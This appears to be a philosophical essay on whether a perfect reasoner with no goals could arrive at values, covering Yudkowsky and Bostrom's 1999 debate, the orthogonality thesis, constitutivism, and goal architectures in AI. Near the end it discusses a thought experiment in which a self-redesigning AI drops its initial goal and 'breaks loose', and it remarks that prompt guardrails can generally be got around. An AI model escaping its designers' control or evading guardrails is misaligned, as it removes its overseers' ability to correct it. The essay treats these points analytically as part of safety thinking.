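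Yudkowsky offered his own life as a counterexample, saying that his fundamental values had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom answered that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but that people do not normally change them by rational choice. He also thought that the values people profess are often closer to official policies than to their real motives. This makes his claim hard to test, because if someone reasons their way out of a value, he can always say it was never fundamental.

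In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom later listed reasons an agent might have to change its own final goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its commitments, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it. It might also simplify a goal that took up too much storage. In each case the reason comes from goals the agent already has, so an agent with no goals would have none of these reasons.

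Bostrom had a sharper objection to Yudkowsky's latest value, "Do what is right". He wrote that it sounds almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which is empty. An AI with only this goal would need to learn what is right from some other source.

Yudkowsky asked Bostrom whether he thought his own fundamental values were true, and Bostrom said he didn't understand the sentence. Yet in the same message he called his values morally far superior to Hitler's, and in December he had spoken of moral truths. He consistently held that someone can know what is moral without wanting to do it.

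Yudkowsky also claimed that he could write an AI that would run without initial goals. Bostrom replied that anything that behaves intelligently must have goals, since intelligent behaviour means purposeful action. A military commander can do his job without emotion, but he has to know what he is trying to achieve. This reply makes goals necessary for intelligent behaviour by definition, but leaves open whether a system could reason without pursuing anything.

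### The orthogonality thesis

Under Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have a goal as odd as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. His caveats exclude only a few combinations of intelligence and goals. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle and does not imply that programmers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they intended.

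Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. An agent could have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, or could become extremely intelligent without forming them. It might also be built so differently from humans that it had nothing like beliefs or desires.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version. He wrote that the thesis is false taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He excluded these, along with goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to check each time. He argued that, with those exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

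One of his best arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI with some goal G. For each available action, the AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took that action, then chooses the one that best achieves G. Together they form a superintelligent system that pursues G, whatever G is. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build an oracle. That is hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions to plan.

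The human-level AI only has to ask the oracle which action would best achieve G. An opponent could object that it might learn so much from the oracle that it changed its goal, but it does not need to learn everything the oracle knows. Armstrong also imagined a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to design an efficient system with goal G. An opponent has to say that the society would fail for some goals, even if it knew in advance that its designs tended to drift towards other goals and tried to prevent this.

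#### What the thesis implies about a system with no final goal

The thesis does not cover systems without a final goal, and Armstrong states in a note that he has to assume an AI has goals. The thesis therefore leaves open whether a system without a final goal could reason its way to a goal.

The thesis is even compatible with what Yudkowsky hoped for in 1996. Suppose that every blank-slate system that reasoned well enough ended up wanting to spread joy. An equally intelligent system that started with the goal of counting sand could still go on counting sand, so the thesis would be true. The thesis does exclude the stronger claim that sufficiently intelligent systems must all give up their original goals for the same new one.

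Constant utility is a borderline case. If every utility function counts as a final goal, a designer could take a superintelligent system that maximizes utility and replace its function with one that assigns every outcome a utility of 5. The system would be intelligent in the sense that it could plan well if it had something to plan for. But Armstrong judges intelligence by how effectively an agent achieves its goals, and by that measure everything this system could do would be equally successful, including erasing its own memory. It would also have no reason to protect itself or its utility function. Bostrom expects agents with almost any final goal to have such reasons, but only because survival and stable goals help them achieve whatever they want.

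Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. Suppose that walls surround RatioBot's world and that the robot always breaks ties by going left. It will end up against the left wall wherever it starts. By Armstrong's test, reaching the left wall is its goal, even though every state has the same value on its list.

### Petersen's reply: final goals have to be learned

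Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, used several of Bostrom's own assumptions to argue that intelligence and final goals are less independent than Bostrom claims. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether something is still a paperclip if no paper or people are left to use it. No programmer can answer every such question in advance, so an AI with a complex final goal has to learn what that goal is.

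Petersen called the difficulty with this Hume's dilemma. If the AI revises its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If there is no standard, the revision is arbitrary and the AI has not learned anything. He suggested that overall coherence among goals and beliefs could be the standard, because it has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal.

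He also appealed to ordinary experience. When Scrooge comes to value company over money, we think his values have improved. Saying that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it tells us little, because happiness is so vague. Working out what we want is often the same process as working out how to get it.

Petersen's example of such reasoning in an AI is a model that averages over possible utility functions, each weighted by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose a factory can make either 30 microscopic paperclips, which are too small to use, or 10 ordinary ones, and the AI is unsure whether unusable clips count. Let p be the probability that they do. The microscopic clips have an expected value of 30p, and the ordinary ones are worth 10 in either case. The AI should make the microscopic clips only if p is greater than one third.

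It can change p as it learns, but only if it has a "value criterion", which determines what makes a utility function the right one. If the criterion is what the designers meant, watching people clip papers together is evidence that only usable clips count. Without a criterion, the same observation is no evidence about which utility function is right. Petersen admits that it is a mystery how anyone could specify the criterion in detail. In February 1999, Bostrom had proposed providing one directly by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its human creators intended.

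The model therefore still needs a standard for value at the start, and Petersen's paperclip maximizer also starts with a rough version of its goal. Coherence can help fill in the details of a rough goal, but a blank-slate system doesn't have one. Petersen's argument gives good grounds to doubt that a final goal must be complete from the beginning, but it doesn't show that a system can begin with nothing it values.

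In the rest of his argument, he tries to get from coherence to ethics. An AI that can copy and rewrite itself will see no sharp line between its future self and a successor that carries on its goals. It will also see that it is a successor of its designers, whose goals are connected to other people's. It will then look for coherence among everyone's goals, which he considers ethical reasoning.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the step back to the designers. People know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to reproduction, but those who use contraception do not usually think they have misunderstood what they want. An AI could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips without sharing their reasons. Petersen gave only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also conceded that his argument might not apply to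 a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as making clips of a precisely specified shape and alloy.

### Whether reason can require an end

Korsgaard challenged the Humean view more directly. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* she argued that nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless some principles direct them to adopt certain ends. For example, if a woman has no reason to want healthy teeth, it is hard to see what requirement she breaks by wanting them and not going to the dentist. If Korsgaard is right, anyone who accepts that reason can require people to take the means to their ends must also accept that it can require them to adopt ends. A blank-slate system that reasoned perfectly might then have to adopt an end.

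A Humean can reverse the argument and conclude that, since reason does not require any ends, it does not strictly require taking the means to an end either. But the Humean can then no longer say that someone who wants a cure and refuses to take it is irrational. This matters less if the question is only what a machine will do, because RatioBot follows its list whether or not anything requires it to.

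Korsgaard's side also has to show which ends reason requires. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who tried to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent. Armstrong mentions another attempt, by Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth's argument starts from what agents must accept because they act for purposes, so it can't begin with a system that has none.

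Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs, but Parfit thought his preference was irrational. Bostrom answered that such a man could still plan perfectly well, so he might be highly intelligent even if he was not fully rational.

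Petersen doubts that the man could plan so well. He discusses Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she must arrange in advance to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. This looks like a failure of planning as well as an odd taste. But Street also described a person who could be coherently indifferent, because on Tuesdays he feels pain but doesn't mind it. Petersen accepts that case, so Hortense's problem is the conflict between her preferences on different days.

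A system that values nothing has no such conflict. If ends can be irrational only by being incoherent, a blank-slate system is faultless and has no reason to change. Parfit, however, holds that the nature of pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it. If he is right, a perfect reasoner would presumably recognize that reason. Bostrom's thesis does not rule this out, because it concerns skill at prediction and planning, whereas Yudkowsky had asked what *perfect* reasoning would correctly produce. Hume would object that a reasoner can recognize a reason without being moved by it. RatioBot could store "pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it" as a true sentence and still go left, unless someone also changed the numbers on its list.

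## The view that reasoning brings aims of its own

A programmer could have typed the sentence about pain into RatioBot. To work out for itself that the sentence is true, RatioBot would need some way to tell true sentences from false ones, and some philosophers think that any system with this ability already cares about something. A system that reasons accepts what its evidence supports and rejects what the evidence rules out, so it treats true conclusions as better than false ones. It also has to treat relevant conclusions as better than irrelevant ones. From "it is raining", a system can validly infer "it is raining or today is Tuesday" and endlessly many similar sentences. If it tried to draw all these inferences, it would never reach a useful conclusion, such as whether to take an umbrella.

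On this view, nobody can build a reasoner that values nothing. A system without these preferences is only a calculator, like Yudkowsky's spreadsheet. His 1996 question would then be about an impossible mind, one that reasons perfectly but starts without values.

### Aims that are part of believing and acting

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) made the view precise by asking what makes something a belief. A detective may assume that the butler did it to test a possibility, imagine it to entertain herself, or believe it to try to get the truth right. She regards the claim as true in all three cases, but with different aims. Philosophers call the last aim "constitutive" of belief, because an attitude without it is not a belief. Someone with no inclination to accept what seems true about the butler therefore has no beliefs about him, rather than irrational ones.

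Velleman compared this with sacrificing a pawn in chess. A player may want to lose because his opponent is a sensitive eight-year-old, but he can lose only if he keeps playing, which means pursuing the game's aim, however half-heartedly. If he just pushes the pieces around, he has stopped playing, and reasons for sacrificing a pawn no longer apply to him. Similarly, evidence gives anyone who forms beliefs on the topic a reason for belief, whatever else they want.

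Velleman thought that action has a constitutive aim too. If a glass falls off the table, your hand may shoot out to catch it before you realize what is happening. This movement has a goal, but Velleman did not count it as a full-blooded action because you did not direct it. If a child calls "Here, catch!" and throws the glass, you catch it because you have accepted that you will. Velleman suggested that the second case adds the aim of being in conscious control of what you do, which he called autonomy. Korsgaard holds a similar view. She thinks that people make themselves into agents by acting, and that the standards for action follow from what action is, just as a house needs a roof because it is a shelter. But she also noted in *The Activity of Reason* that belief and action may differ. Many philosophers expect reasons to settle what to believe because belief aims at truth, but action has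 no equally obvious aim.

These aims would give a blank-slate system very little to do. The aim of truth governs how a mind treats evidence on a topic, but Velleman left open whether to take up a topic at all. A mind could have flawless beliefs about prime numbers and never think about anything else. Autonomy concerns how someone directs their behaviour, not what the behaviour is for. Velleman also argued that the constitutive aim of action cannot be one of an agent's ends, because only something that is already an agent can have ends.

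Another of his arguments is a problem for the interim goal. He pointed out that nobody can hunt for something described only as "the quarry", or play a game whose only object is "winning", because a hunt needs a particular animal and a game needs a particular way to win. Practical reasoning likewise needs a more definite object than "the thing to do". A system whose only task is to find the goal that has value, with no criterion for recognizing it, lacks such an object. Bostrom had made much the same objection to "do what is right".

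### Whether anyone has to be an agent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asked why anyone should care what is constitutive of agency. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim agency requires. When a philosopher explains that nothing counts as an agent without this aim, the shmagent replies that it is happy not to be one. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, and the rules cannot supply that reason. If agency is like chess, its standards bind only those who have some independent reason to be agents.

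Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replied that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls within agency, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to play are all things that agents do. Second, agency is "closed", meaning that we can't step outside it to question it. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether the game is worth playing, but someone who asks whether there is any reason to be an agent is still asking for reasons and weighing them, as agents do. A shmagent that argues its case is therefore an agent. Something truly indifferent to reasons might make the same sounds, but Ferrero thought this would pose no threat, because it would only be repeating words.

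Enoch had suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, without accepting its aims. Ferrero answered that people can do this with chess but not with agency. A woman held at gunpoint might make all the right moves only to save her life, and so merely pretend to play. But pretending is an intentional action, he argued, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

If Ferrero is right, Yudkowsky's reasoner becomes an agent as soon as it asks whether any goal is worth pursuing, and is then subject to the standards of giving and asking for reasons. But Ferrero did not try to show that these standards favour any particular goal. He also accepted that things wholly indifferent to reasons can exist, and denied only that they can challenge a philosopher. For an engineer who wants to know whether a system without goals is possible, it does not matter whether that system could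 argue with a philosopher.

*Constitutivism* is the attempt to derive norms from the nature of agency. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends it by arguing that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. But Singh argues in *What’s in an Aim?* that an aim shared by all agents would explain why its standard applies to every agent, not why the standard has authority over any of them. If everyone had an urge to count stairs that they could not get rid of, they could still ask whether they had any reason to count stairs. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about inherited goals.

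### Choosing what to compute next

Computer scientists met a related question as a practical problem. A program with limited time cannot do every calculation that might help, so it has to choose. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that it choose its calculations as it chooses its actions, by their expected results. The value of a computation c is the expected improvement in the program's eventual action, less the cost of computing:

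VOC(c) = E[maxₐ EU(a | c)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c)

The first term is the expected utility of the action the program would choose after seeing the result of c, averaged over the possible results. The second is the expected utility of the action it would choose now.

In the penicillin case, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Suppose the 0.9 reflects a 10 per cent chance that the sister has an allergy that makes the drug fatal, and that the drug is certain to work otherwise. The program has her medical records in memory and could search them to find out whether she has the allergy. If she doesn't, the program gives penicillin and she lives. If she does, the program withholds it and she has a 0.3 chance of living. The expected utility with the search is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, which is 0.03 higher than giving the drug without searching. If the delay lowers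 expected utility by 0.01, the search still gives a net gain of 0.02 and the program should do it. If the delay lowers it by 0.05, the program should give the drug at once.

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, advises against computations that take more time than they are worth and computations that cannot make a difference. An example of the second kind would be a search that could only move the drug's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95 or 0.85. The program would give the drug in either case, so the search would not improve its decision.

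Under constant utility, every computation is of this second kind, because all actions tie at the same value u whatever the program learns. The best action is worth u before the computation and u after it, so

VOC(c) = u − u − cost(c) = −cost(c)

A program that gives every outcome the same utility has no reason to prefer stopping to thinking. It gives the same utility to an outcome that comes a minute later, so the delay doesn't lower utility and every computation has a value of zero. Stopping at once would be better only if thinking lowered utility. A system that stops because thinking takes time has a utility function that puts some value on time.

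This result supports half of the view, because a program that chooses its calculations by Russell and Wefald's rule needs something to value. But the value comes from the action the thinking serves, such as saving the sister, so the reasoning has no aim of its own, which is closer to Hume's view than to Velleman's.

Russell and Wefald assume, in Liu's summary, that a program knows what each action leads to but not how much utility the outcome has. A chess program, for example, knows exactly which arrangement of pieces a move produces but has to search to estimate how good that arrangement is. Searching therefore changes its estimates of utility, much as Yudkowsky hoped thinking would change a blank-slate system's. But the chess program is estimating how likely a position is to lead to checkmate, and a human decided that checkmate was worth having.

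The rule can't govern all of a program's reasoning either. Working out the value of a computation takes computation, and working out whether that extra computation is worthwhile takes more. A program that did this before every step would never finish, like Carroll's Achilles. To finish, a program has to follow some procedure that it has not evaluated.

### Knowledge as the only reward

A designer who does not want to choose an outside goal could reward an agent simply for learning. Laurent Orseau introduced such "knowledge-seeking agents" in 2011. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of several idealized agents, explains that Orseau's design removes the need for an arbitrary reward. The amount the agent learns is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen which environments to consider possible and how likely each is at the start.

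The agent gives each possible environment ν a probability w(ν). Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

H(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

This is 0 bits when the agent is certain and 1 bit when it is torn equally between two environments. If an observation e changes the probabilities from w to wₑ, the information gain is H(w) − H(wₑ). The expected gain from an action a is

IG(a) = Σₑ P(e | a) × [H(w) − H(wₑ)]

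and the agent acts so as to make the total expected gain over its planning period as high as possible. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the gain as the relative entropy between the beliefs after an observation and the beliefs before it, which measures how far the observation moves them. The two versions have the same average.

Suppose an agent in a closed room thinks the place outside is equally likely to be a garden or a street. It can open a shutter and see which it is, or look through a dirty window and get the right answer nine times out of ten. There is also a machine that shows one of four pictures at random.

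| Action | Unpredictability of what the agent will see | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open the shutter | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Look through the dirty window | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Play the picture machine | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Do nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The knowledge-seeking agent opens the shutter. The entropy-seeking agent, an earlier version of the design, goes by the middle column and plays the machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that entropy-seeking works badly in environments with randomness because noise distracts the agent from finding out which environment it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents approach the best possible performance in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. The agent that seeks information gain also learns to predict the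 results of actions it did not take.

Once the shutter is open, the agent in the room is certain what is outside. Every action then has an expected gain of zero, so the agent is in the same position as the constant-utility RatioBot. In a richer world, it would take longer to reach that position.

Knowledge-seeking agents show that a system can act with purpose without any goal concerning joy, survival or paperclips, but they do not show that reasoning supplies the purpose. *AIXIjs* classes them as utility agents, for which a designer has to choose a utility function, and the designer could just as easily have put a minus sign in front of the information gain. The agent would then leave the shutter closed, but it would still change its beliefs by the right amount if someone else opened it. It would reason faultlessly from the evidence it had, even if someone might object that a perfect reasoner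 would not avoid evidence. It would differ from the knowledge-seeking agent only in what it did to get more evidence, which is the choice that Velleman left open.

#### Curiosity without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a cruder form of curiosity. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The reward in a video game is normally the score, but these agents were rewarded for prediction errors. At each step, a neural network predicted a compressed description of what the agent would see next, and the reward was the squared difference between the prediction and the actual result. The reward was therefore highest in places the agent had rarely visited or could not yet predict.

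The researchers ran these agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robotics tasks and two mazes. They used the scores only to measure how well the agents played. They also removed the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal what the designers wanted. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, an agent given only a reward of 1 for each moment it stays alive can score highly. Without the signal, death was an event like any other, but survival still became an instrumental goal of curiosity. The agents learned to avoid dying because it sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could easily predict.

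In most of the games, the agents' scores rose during training. Curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when the compressed descriptions focused on things the agent could affect, and in 70 per cent when the descriptions came from a network with random, fixed settings. The *Mario* agent discovered 11 levels when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game at once. With curious agents on both sides, *Pong* rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game. But in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play.

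Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often led to high scores because game designers arrange their games to keep showing players something new. If so, the agents benefited from human judgements about what is worth doing, which the designers had built into the games. Curiosity was less helpful when the researchers put a television in a nine-room maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent also received a reward for reaching the last room. It could never predict the next channel, so it kept getting curiosity reward from the television. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents did eventually reach the last room consistently.

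Orseau's theory remains a reference for work on idealized agents, such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). Researchers have also applied information gain to language models, but with a task attached. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) concerns agents that look up documents to answer a question. It defines information gain as the drop in the agent's uncertainty about the answer, so a document irrelevant to the question provides none. According to the paper, the expected gain is never negative for an ideal reasoner, but a misleading document can leave a real model less certain than before. In training, the researchers used a variant of this measure that depends on the reference answer. Knowledge here is a means to answering a question that somebody else has chosen, whereas for Orseau's agents it is the final goal.

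### A prover that works in a fixed order

A simple machine can test whether reasoning needs even this much. It has ten symbols, some axioms of arithmetic and some rules of inference. It writes out every possible string of symbols, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. It checks whether each string is a valid proof, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If so, it prints the last line as a theorem. Every proof is a finite string, so the machine eventually reaches each one. AM, by contrast, chose its tasks by how interesting they seemed.

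The prover schedules its work without ranking it by importance, as a bakery does when it serves customers in ticket order. A hospital that treats heart attacks before sprained ankles, by contrast, has to judge whose need is greater. The prover takes short strings first without valuing them, since it never compares two strings and picks the shorter. It only moves to the next one, as a counter goes from 7 to 8. If a programmer reversed the alphabet, the prover would work through the new order, and nothing in it would register the change as a gain or a loss.

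The prover would also be too slow to be useful. It would have to go through about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ shorter strings before reaching a proof of 20 symbols, which would take about 350 years at a billion strings a second, and most interesting proofs are far longer. A defender of the view can fairly say that this prover is a calculator and not a mind. Anything that reaches useful conclusions in a reasonable time has to try promising inferences first, and "promising" means likely to lead to a particular result.

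This is the strongest argument for the view, but it shows only that efficient reasoning needs a question. If a user types in a conjecture, a better prover can rank its next steps by how likely they are to lead to a proof. Proving the conjecture is then the prover's goal in the ordinary sense, because it chooses its steps to reach that proof. But the user supplied that goal, and the prover would have worked just as well on the opposite conjecture. And if perfect reasoning has no time limit, taking steps in a fixed order would be enough.

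#### Whether a norm of correctness is a goal

The prover sorts valid proofs from other strings, which may look like a preference for truth. Velleman allowed that a belief can aim at truth because of how the mind's mechanisms work, even if the person has no such aim. The function of the prover's checking routine is to let only valid proofs through, so the prover has an aim in this thin sense.

Philosophers disagree about whether such an aim is a goal at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* distinguishes teleological readings, on which believing involves something like the pursuit of truth, from normative ones, on which truth is the standard a belief has to meet. It also lists more minimal readings. Singh sets out Nishi Shah's dilemma for the teleological readings. When people ask themselves whether to believe that it is raining, they immediately turn to whether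 it *is* raining, and only evidence about the rain counts. A disposition to seek truth that is strong enough to explain this should also prevent wishful thinking, which plainly does influence beliefs. A disposition weak enough to allow wishful thinking cannot explain why only evidence counts when people deliberate. Singh reports that Velleman gave up the teleological reading of belief because of Shah's arguments. *Is There an ‘Ought’ in Belief?* argues, against the normative reading, that a norm of truth does nothing to explain why only evidence counts in deliberation.

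If truth is a standard and not a goal, a system can be subject to it without pursuing anything. A street map is incorrect if it shows a bridge that does not exist, but the map is not trying to match the streets. Likewise, if a programmer gave the prover a faulty rule, some of its proofs would be invalid, and the machine would have no goal of correcting the error.

A goal would affect what the prover does. Suppose a second search order were available that produces a thousand theorems in the time the present one takes to produce ten. A system with the goal of finding truths would switch. The prover has no part that could compare the two orders, and whoever added one would have to decide whether more theorems are better than fewer. The prover's rules of inference determine only what follows from the axioms, so they do not settle whether finding more theorems is worthwhile.

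## Choosing without stored goals

The prover never has to weigh one step against another, because its order determines the next step. On 25 February 1999 Yudkowsky made the bolder claim that a mind could choose what to do without containing any object labelled "goal". He thought a system could make choices if it could reason abstractly, reason about its own thinking and learn rules of thumb from experience. It would represent a choice as it represents anything else, apply its rules of thumb to that representation, and turn the conclusion into a decision. Depending on what it knew, it might serve joy, intelligence or whatever its programmers told it to.

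Yudkowsky supported this with the example of human emotions. A man who gets angry acquires the goal of hitting someone and also thinks worse of that person. Yudkowsky argued that emotions would control people badly if they supplied desires without changing opinions. On this view, making a mind choose differently requires giving it different reasons. He also expected choices to shift, perhaps very slightly, as a mind became more intelligent, so he did not believe in a perfectly constant goal system.

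### Goals as shortcuts

Less than three hours later, Yudkowsky compared a goal to a cache, which in programming is a stored result that saves repeating a calculation. He now thought that a goal stores a piece of reasoning that repeatedly links a class of facts to a class of choices.

Suppose a woman who starts work at nine calculates that she needs the 8:15 train. From then on she has the goal of reaching the station by 8:15. If it rains she takes the bus, and if the bus is late she runs, without thinking again about why she needs that train. The goal saves her time, but like the stored 350 in the Goal class, it will be out of date if the railway changes its timetable.

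This account fits instrumental goals well but final goals badly. Anyone who deletes a cached result can repeat the calculation, but "Maximize joy" was never the result of a calculation, so there is nothing to repeat. The woman could recalculate her journey every morning and would still need a reason to go to work. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his account might not hold for initial goals, though he thought an AI with an initial goal would notice that the account held for the rest of its practical reasoning.

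### Two AIs that redesign themselves

Yudkowsky then compared two AIs that he and Bostrom might have designed a week earlier. "Bostrom's" AI starts with the goal of maximizing joy and has no reasons for it. "Yudkowsky's" AI starts with the interim goal system, which reasons from the possibility that something has value, and he set it up to treat pleasure as more likely to be good than pain. Both have precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". At first the two AIs make almost the same choices but would justify them differently.

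Both AIs then discover, as Yudkowsky just had, that goals are a clumsy way to cache decisions, and they replace their goal systems with something more flexible. Yudkowsky's own AI loses its interim logic and shuts down unless it thinks ahead and first rewrites that logic in the terms of the new system. In that case, it carries on with slightly different priorities.

Bostrom's AI may decide that its initial goal is just a by-product of a bad caching method, especially if its programmers gave it a false explanation of why the goal was there, and then abandon the goal. Other commands in its code may keep it running, and it may form new goals from a knowledge base that nobody designed for the purpose. Yudkowsky concluded that initial goals can't be translated into the new system, so this AI will either keep an inferior goal system or "break loose".

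This is a thought experiment. Nobody built either AI, and Yudkowsky decided what each would do. He said the designs differed in exactly one way, but he also gave them different precautions. His own AI had reasoned, probabilistic rules of thumb, and Bostrom's had absolute certainties, more initial goals or special-purpose code. If Bostrom's AI broke loose, the cause could be its precautions rather than its goal. Yudkowsky added that if either man had designed his AI with any care, it would have asked for advice before changing its goal system.

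His conclusion depends on the doubtful claim that an initial goal can't be translated. When people move an address book to a new phone, they copy every number, even though none comes with a reason. The AI could likewise copy "prefer options with more joy" into its new system. It would have a motive to, because a version of itself indifferent to joy would probably produce less joy. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 23 February, Bostrom had already said that a being with a fundamental value does not, by definition, want to change it.

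On 28 February Yudkowsky repeated that goals designed as arbitrary would not last until an AI was far beyond human intelligence. He predicted that such AIs would keep changing and their designers would keep shutting them down. Bostrom's point counts against an AI making such a change deliberately, but it does not rule out an AI misunderstanding what part of its own code is for and deleting it. The story of the two AIs is more convincing as a warning about that mistake.

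### Whether reasons protect a goal

Yudkowsky gave four reasons for expecting his own AI to do better: distribution, reduction, simplicity and declarativity. Distribution means that support for the goal is spread through the knowledge base and the methods of reasoning, so an AI that loses the statement of the goal can rebuild it. In *Summary*, a short follow-up message, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote, "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates." Reduction means that the goal breaks down into simple links in a chain of reasoning, which an AI can handle more easily than one unexplained block.

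But reduction can make a goal more fragile. If a goal depends on a chain of ten beliefs, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving a redesign, the whole chain has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of surviving. An unexplained goal with a 95 per cent chance of surviving would be safer. If four independent chains like this support the goal, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97 per cent. So reasons protect a goal if they form several independent chains. A designer could also store four copies of the unexplained goal, but an AI that mistook one for a by-product would probably make the same mistake about the other three.

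The argument from simplicity is that initial goals are a special case that distorts the general design and is awkward to translate. This is true of Yudkowsky's own design, in which goals normally need a justification, but not of RatioBot, where every value is just a number on a list and an initial goal breaks no general rule.

Yudkowsky used "declarativity" to mean that an AI should hold its precautions and commands as thoughts rather than as program code, since thoughts carry over better to a new design. This is sensible, but "maximize joy" can also be a thought. He ruled it out by requiring a declared thought to have a justification and to follow from a general rule. That requirement assumes that unjustified goals are defective, which is what the comparison was supposed to show.

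### Robots with and without goals in memory

Engineers have built systems with explicit goals and systems without them. A belief-desire-intention system keeps separate records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. A delivery robot might record that a parcel is in the lobby, that the parcel should be on the third floor, and that the robot will take the lift. If the lift breaks down, the robot can drop the plan, keep the goal and look for the stairs.

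Soar, a general architecture for problem solving that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, also represents its goals. When it cannot determine what to do next, it creates a subgoal to resolve the difficulty. It then stores the solution as a rule, so that it can act at once the next time. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of caching, except that Soar starts with the goal, and the rule saves it from repeating the reasoning that served that goal.

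Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots without a central goal store. He built them in layers, each of which connected sensors to movement fairly directly. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory that collected drink cans, closed its hand whenever something came between its fingers and drew back its arm whenever the hand had closed. If someone put a can in its hand, Herbert took it away as if it had found the can itself. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes Brooks's later explanation that he rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allowed partial models of the world.

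Pattie Maes, also at MIT, developed a design between these two. In her behaviour networks, as *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* describes them, each possible action is a node, and activation spreading through the network determines which action the system takes. The network can handle several conflicting goals at once. Goals are still present because they feed activation into the network, although no planner uses them. In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes (1994) still defined autonomous agents as systems that try to satisfy goals or motivations. Other engineers combined goal-directed deliberation with reactive behaviour, as *A Hybrid Connectionist and BDI Architecture for Modeling* does for mobile robots.

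Herbert shows that a machine can do something useful without a stored goal. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, because his AI was supposed to choose by reasoning and Herbert did not reason. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) accepted that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning or thought, but argued that it can get only so far without concepts. Herbert's behaviour also reflected a goal of its builders, who arranged the layers so that cans would end up in its hand.

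### Goertzel's deletion test

Engineers could check Yudkowsky's prediction that an integrated goal regenerates, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a way to do so in *Goals That Grow Back* (2026). He considers what happens when someone deletes the sentence that states a system's goal. He says that the system "possesses" the goal if its ordinary processes, such as inference and memory, rebuild a roughly equivalent one that again controls what the system does. If the words come back but don't affect behaviour, the system fails the test. The post is undated, but Goertzel wrote it on the morning he was to open the AGI-26 conference, which the AGI Society (2026) lists for 27 to 31 July.

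He thinks most current AI systems would fail this test. A language model's goal is in its prompt, and the model could just as easily pursue the opposite goal, apart from guardrails that people can generally get around. He also considers reinforcement learning little better, because a programmer could replace the reward function and leave the network unchanged. This is fair for goals that exist only in a prompt, but it overlooks how training has changed the network. A model that learned to be polite in training may stay polite after someone deletes "be polite" from its prompt. So anyone running the test has to decide whether the goal is the sentence in the prompt or the trained disposition, which is much harder to remove.

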